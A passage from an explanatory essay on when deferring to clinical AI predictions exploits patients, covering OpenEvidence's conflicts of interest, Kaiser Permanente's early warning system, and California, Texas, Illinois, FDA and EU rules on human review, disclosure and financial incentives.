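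Models can also favour a company that hasn't paid for favourable treatment. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, warns that a model can become an "unwitting sales representative" for one manufacturer, whatever the cause of its bias. A developer exploits patients if it learns of such a bias from an audit and leaves it alone because the manufacturer is a good customer, but not if it couldn't have known about the bias.

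OpenEvidence's other conflicts of interest make its quality harder to judge. The Mayo Clinic has both invested in the company and evaluated it, Avvenire notes. The evaluation praised its accuracy on just five patient cases and, according to Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, found a more limited effect on treatment decisions. A larger comparison in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 found that three general-purpose models did better than OpenEvidence on all three tests, including one with 100 real questions from doctors. A letter in the same journal later questioned how far those results apply. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, responds to such findings by saying that there is no contest over which tool doctors use and trust. His response addresses the tool's popularity rather than its quality, and Practice Fusion's alerts also reached many doctors.

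On present evidence, OpenEvidence has a serious conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that it exploits patients. It resembles Southside when the clinic accepts the supplier's $200 and still recommends the test only to patients who need it. It would be exploiting patients if the advertisements led to worse or more expensive treatment. The company could test this by withholding an advertisement from a random half of its doctors and comparing what the two halves prescribe. Advertisers would probably want those results too, so it is reasonable to ask the company to publish them.

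### Kaiser Permanente's early warning system

Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and hospital system, built a model to predict which patients on its ordinary wards in Northern California were about to deteriorate. The model updated its estimates every hour. When a patient's risk passed a threshold, a nurse at a remote centre reviewed the patient's record and, if the alert seemed sound, called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who followed a set protocol. Ward staff therefore didn't have to deal with every false alarm.

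Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. Kaiser had introduced the system at 19 hospitals one after another, so they could compare patients who triggered an alert with similar patients whose scores would have triggered one if the system had been running. After adjustment, the patients with alerts were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. Kaiser's own researchers did the study and didn't randomise patients, so some of the difference may have other causes. The study is still far better evidence than most hospitals have for their tools.

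This case isn't exploitation, although staff did defer to a prediction in a meaningful way, acting on patients they might not otherwise have worried about. Kaiser may also have gained, because it collects premiums in advance and saves money when fewer patients need intensive care. But any savings came from keeping patients well, and would have been just as large if every patient had understood the model perfectly. Patients got the care they were owed, and few of them would probably have objected if a nurse had explained the system at the bedside.

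Kaiser and UnitedHealth both collect money in advance and save when patients need less care, so this payment model can't be what makes a prediction exploitative. Kaiser used high scores to send nurses to patients' bedsides, while the Lokken lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying for patients' stays based on low predictions of how many days they would need. If Kaiser began using low scores to send patients home early, and didn't check how they fared, its system would have to be judged again even though the model hadn't changed.

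## What do laws and professional rules require?

Recent laws on clinical AI mostly require a human to take part in the decision. Some require that the patient be told about the AI, and a few try to improve how the human reviews its output. These laws hardly mention financial interests that could distort care, which they leave to older laws and professional codes.

### California's AB 1979

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The definition includes any AI whose prediction or recommendation aids decisions about diagnosis,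 treatment or the timing of care, so a sepsis score based on machine learning would count. If a clinical function legally requires a licence, these organisations also must not let AI perform it alone or direct unlicensed staff in performing it.

Earlier versions of the bill demanded more:

| Version (2026) | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| March 19 | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement |
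| April 23 | No clinical decision based solely on AI output, and a professional exercises independent judgement when approving a decision based on it |
| June 22 | The same ban, but the professional only has to retain the ability to exercise judgement |
| July 2 | Reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains that ability, and no ban on decisions based solely on AI output |

The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes the March version of the bill, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the April version, and CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) describes the later changes. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) confirms that the July amendments deleted the ban on decisions based solely on AI output, and the enacted text doesn't restore it. The board's staff had worried that earlier versions were too broad.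 Writing for the California Hospital Association, Farouk (2026) urged legislators in *AB 1979 (Bonta)* to vote no, but the association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as neutral on the amended bill.

The change from exercising judgement to retaining the ability to exercise it matters because a doctor who accepts every output unread still has the ability to reject them. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises the law as ensuring that a provider exercises independent judgement, which fits the April version better than the enacted one. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) more accurately describes a duty to preserve the ability to exercise it.

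Assembly Member Mia Bonta, the bill's author, cited evidence that human review isn't enough. Her statement supporting the bill mentions the 2023 experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, even though they could all disagree with it.

### Can a doctor approve recommendations in batches?

Suppose a clinic's software proposes new doses for 60 patients with high blood pressure every evening, and a doctor can approve them all with one click. AB 1979 doesn't require her to spend a minimum amount of time on each patient, open a record, or give a reason.

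The clinic could argue that she was free to open any of the 60 records. A critic could reply that reasonable steps must include enough time to read them, and that if nobody read the recommendations, the software prescribed the drugs by itself, which the law forbids. Boards and courts will have to decide between these interpretations after the law takes effect. The deleted ban might not have settled the matter, since a doctor who glanced at each patient's age before clicking could claim that she hadn't relied solely on the output.

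Older rules may give a clearer answer. In its August analysis of the bill, the Medical Board of California says a doctor must meet the standard of care, which is the care other reasonably careful doctors would give in similar circumstances. Before prescribing, she also needs an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason for the drug, but she doesn't have to see the patient in person or in real time if the standard of care allows it. Approving 60 small dose changes together could be lawful if she had recently examined the patients and other careful doctors would do the same.

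Banning batches altogether would be a mistake, because a reviewer who checks every output of a very accurate tool can add more errors than she removes. AB 1979 may already cause some trouble for tools that work without a clinician, such as IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the retina. A clinic may need a licensed person to adopt IDx-DR's result if regulators treat it as a diagnosis, but may not if they treat it as a test result, like a blood count.

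Enforcement is weaker against hospitals than against doctors. The July version of the bill would have subjected hospitals and clinics to specific penalties in the state's Health and Safety Code, but the enacted version doesn't mention them. It gives the medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, lets licensing boards seek injunctions against unlicensed practice, and preserves other existing remedies. A hospital that gives a radiologist ten seconds per scan may be breaking the law, but the law is easier to enforce against the radiologist.

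### SB 503 and the two vetoed bills

Newsom also signed SB 503, which takes effect on the same day. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers and healthcare providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support systems with a known or foreseeable risk of harming people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Developers must tell providers what data they used to train each of these systems, how they tested it, what its limits are and how to monitor it. Providers must then monitor the system and take reasonable steps to reduce bias.

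This could improve review, because a doctor can't allow for a weakness that nobody has told her hospital about. But the documents go to the hospital, not the patient, and the law doesn't cover a tool that performs equally badly for everyone.

One of the vetoed bills, AB 2575, would have helped clinicians like Adam Hart, the Henderson nurse who objected to the fluids. According to an April summary by the California Legislature (2026), hospitals would have had to tell staff that they could override an output when their judgement or the standard of care called for it. Employers couldn't have punished a worker solely for overriding or following an output. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) notes that workers would still have had to meet the standard of care.

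AB 2575 would also have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an output was a superseding cause of the harm, meaning an intervening event that relieves them of liability. According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the labor commissioner, who would have received complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge them. The first objection has some merit, because an employer who wanted to punish a nurse for an override could usually find a second reason, and a nurse disciplined for a dangerous override could claim retaliation.

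California protected professional judgment but did not adopt the protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026). General laws on retaliation may cover some of these clinicians, but a nurse who is worried about her job may not want to test whether they cover her.

The other vetoed bill, SB 903, would have limited AI in psychotherapy mostly to administrative and supporting work. It would have required patients' informed consent before AI recorded or screened them, and required a licensed professional to approve AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans. Newsom thought its definitions were so broad that they could harm legitimate clinical tools.

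### Disclosure and human review in other American laws

Since 2025, California has required health care providers to disclose some uses of AI to patients. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a provider uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. The message must include a disclaimer and tell the patient how to reach a person. A message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed is exempt, so human review can replace disclosure under this law.

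AB 3030 doesn't cover a risk score that guides what a doctor says in person. The Medical Board of California says the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require physicians to tell patients that they use AI. A heart clinic in California could therefore recommend an invasive test because of a model's prediction without mentioning the model.

Texas requires more. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI to help with diagnosis and to recommend treatment based on a patient's record. They must tell patients that they use it and follow the Texas Medical Board's standards when reviewing the records it creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a service or treatment by the day it begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Neither law requires doctors to tell patients how often the tool is wrong, how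 far they deferred to it or who profits, so a sentence on a form might be enough to meet the disclosure requirements.

Illinois regulates therapy more strictly. HB 1806, in force since August 2025, forbids AI to make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. Therapists need a client's written consent before using AI to record or transcribe sessions. According to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*, Nevada bans AI mental health chatbots, while Utah allows them if they disclose that they are AI.

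Separate laws cover insurers. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) describes a law that requires a licensed professional, not software, to decide whether care is medically necessary. It applies to state-regulated plans and sets standards for fairness and for considering the individual patient. A doctor who signed a denial every second would formally be making the decisions but could hardly be considering each patient. In 2024, Medicare's regulator told private Medicare Advantage insurers that they can't end a patient's post-acute care based only on a predicted length of stay. That guidance is directly relevant to tools like nH Predict, but it too leaves open how much a human reviewer has to do.

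### When the FDA leaves review to the clinician

Congress exempted some decision support software from medical device regulation in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance, which isn't legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on January 29, lists four criteria that software must meet to be exempt:

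1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory devices or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on it.

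For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the intended patients and the required inputs. It also recommends that they explain in plain language how they built and tested the model, show relevant facts about the patient, and note any missing data. The clinician doesn't need to follow the whole calculation. This resembles Durán and Jongsma's view that evidence of reliability matters more than insight into the algorithm, although the FDA adds that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

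Software for time-critical decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA assumes that the clinician won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation and will be more prone to automation bias. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA hasn't said exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

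The heart example also shows how the agency has relaxed its approach, since it will now tolerate software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that the January guidance allows more products to reach the market without prior FDA review.

The exemption makes sense if clinicians actually review the basis of recommendations. But the fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, while the hospital decides how much time its staff have for that review. Even with enough time, review can fail, as it did for some of the physicians who could see the sources behind CORA's answers about skin disease.

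### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the quality of review in more detail than the American laws do. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

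A nurse who knew about a patient's catheter but couldn't change the treatment would therefore not satisfy the Act. It is less clear whether a radiologist with ten seconds per scan would, because neither article sets a minimum time. Knowing about automation bias may not help her much, since physicians with AI training in the Pakistan trial still followed errors planted in the AI's output.

The Act requires hospitals to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them, and it lets people ask for an explanation if such a decision significantly harms their interests. These duties apply only to uses on a special list. Emergency patient triage is on it, but most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside certification, not because it is on the list. So the Act could give a patient the right to know that AI ranked her in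 the emergency department queue, but not that AI recommended her surgery.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses on the list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already applies. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It also gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could argue that the same reasoning applies when a doctor approves scores without reading them, though the case was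 about lending, not medicine.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban doesn't list illness or ignorance of medicine, although a long illness might count as a disability. It therefore probably wouldn't cover most patients at Southside, the hypothetical clinic that lowered its threshold to earn more commission.

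### What professional bodies ask of doctors

The American Medical Association's 2024 principles on AI generally call for a human who can intervene in medical decisions, and for human judgement to come in earlier when the potential harm is greater. They also call for disclosure when AI directly affects care. The association wants organisations to bear the liability when they force physicians to use a system and so prevent them from reducing its risks. California's AB 2575, which was vetoed, had a similar aim.

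The World Medical Association's 2025 statement on AI likewise asks that a physician stay involved and keep responsibility for clinical decisions.

Ahpra, which regulates Australian health practitioners, gives more practical guidance. Practitioners remain responsible for care whatever tool they use, and must apply their own judgement to its output. They should know how the developer trained and tested the tool, what it is for and where it fails. They should also tell patients about the AI in a way that suits its use, and get informed consent when a tool needs patients' personal data.

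The older codes of ethics have more rules about money. The American Medical Association's code forbids physicians to put their own financial interests above their patients' welfare. The World Medical Association's code goes further and forbids physicians to let possible benefits to themselves or their institutions influence their judgement. If a doctor knew that Southside had lowered its threshold to earn commissions, following that threshold would clearly break this rule. But neither code binds the clinic's managers unless they are also physicians.

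### Where lawful deference can still be exploitative

As of late 2026, the rules apply and reach as follows:

| Rule | Applies | Human takes part | Quality of review | Patient's knowledge | Financial conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1979 | From January 2027 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| California SB 503 | From January 2027 | No | Indirectly | No | No |
| California AB 3030 | Now | No, but review removes the duty | No | AI-generated messages | No |
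| Texas SB 1188 and HB 149 | Now | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Now | Yes, in therapy | Partly | Recorded sessions | No |
| FDA guidance | Now, not binding | Assumes it | Partly | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes | Listed uses | No |
| EU data protection law | Now | Limits solely automated decisions | Little | Yes | No |
| Professional guidance and codes | Now | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes, for physicians |

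American law addresses some financial conflicts. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay or accept money for referrals that federal health programmes cover, and California prohibits paying clinicians for referrals regardless of who pays the bill. Southside's $200 from the supplier would probably be illegal in California.

Now suppose Southside opens in California in 2027, buys its own equipment and makes $200 profit on each test. No supplier is paying for recommendations, so the kickback laws are much less likely to apply. The managers again set the threshold at 4% instead of 10%. The doctor earns a fixed salary, sees the risk estimate and how the developer tested the model, and can reject its recommendations. She usually accepts them because she assumes the threshold is based on medical evidence.

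The clinic can argue that it complies with AB 1979, since the clinician can disagree with the AI. SB 503 doesn't help, because the low threshold affects all groups alike. AB 3030 doesn't apply, because she speaks to patients herself. In Texas she would have to mention the AI, but not the threshold or the profit. She also doesn't clearly violate the professional codes, because she isn't knowingly putting anyone's income above her patients' welfare. A patient or insurer might sue over unnecessary tests, but they would first have to learn about the threshold, and the clinic could call it a cautious medical choice.

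By the four-question test, this is still exploitation, for the same reasons as when the supplier paid the $200.

Northside, the clinic with a fixed budget, could exploit patients even less visibly by raising its threshold to save money on tests. No money would change hands, and the doctor would have no recommendation to reject. Patients who never heard about the test would be unlikely to complain to a regulator.
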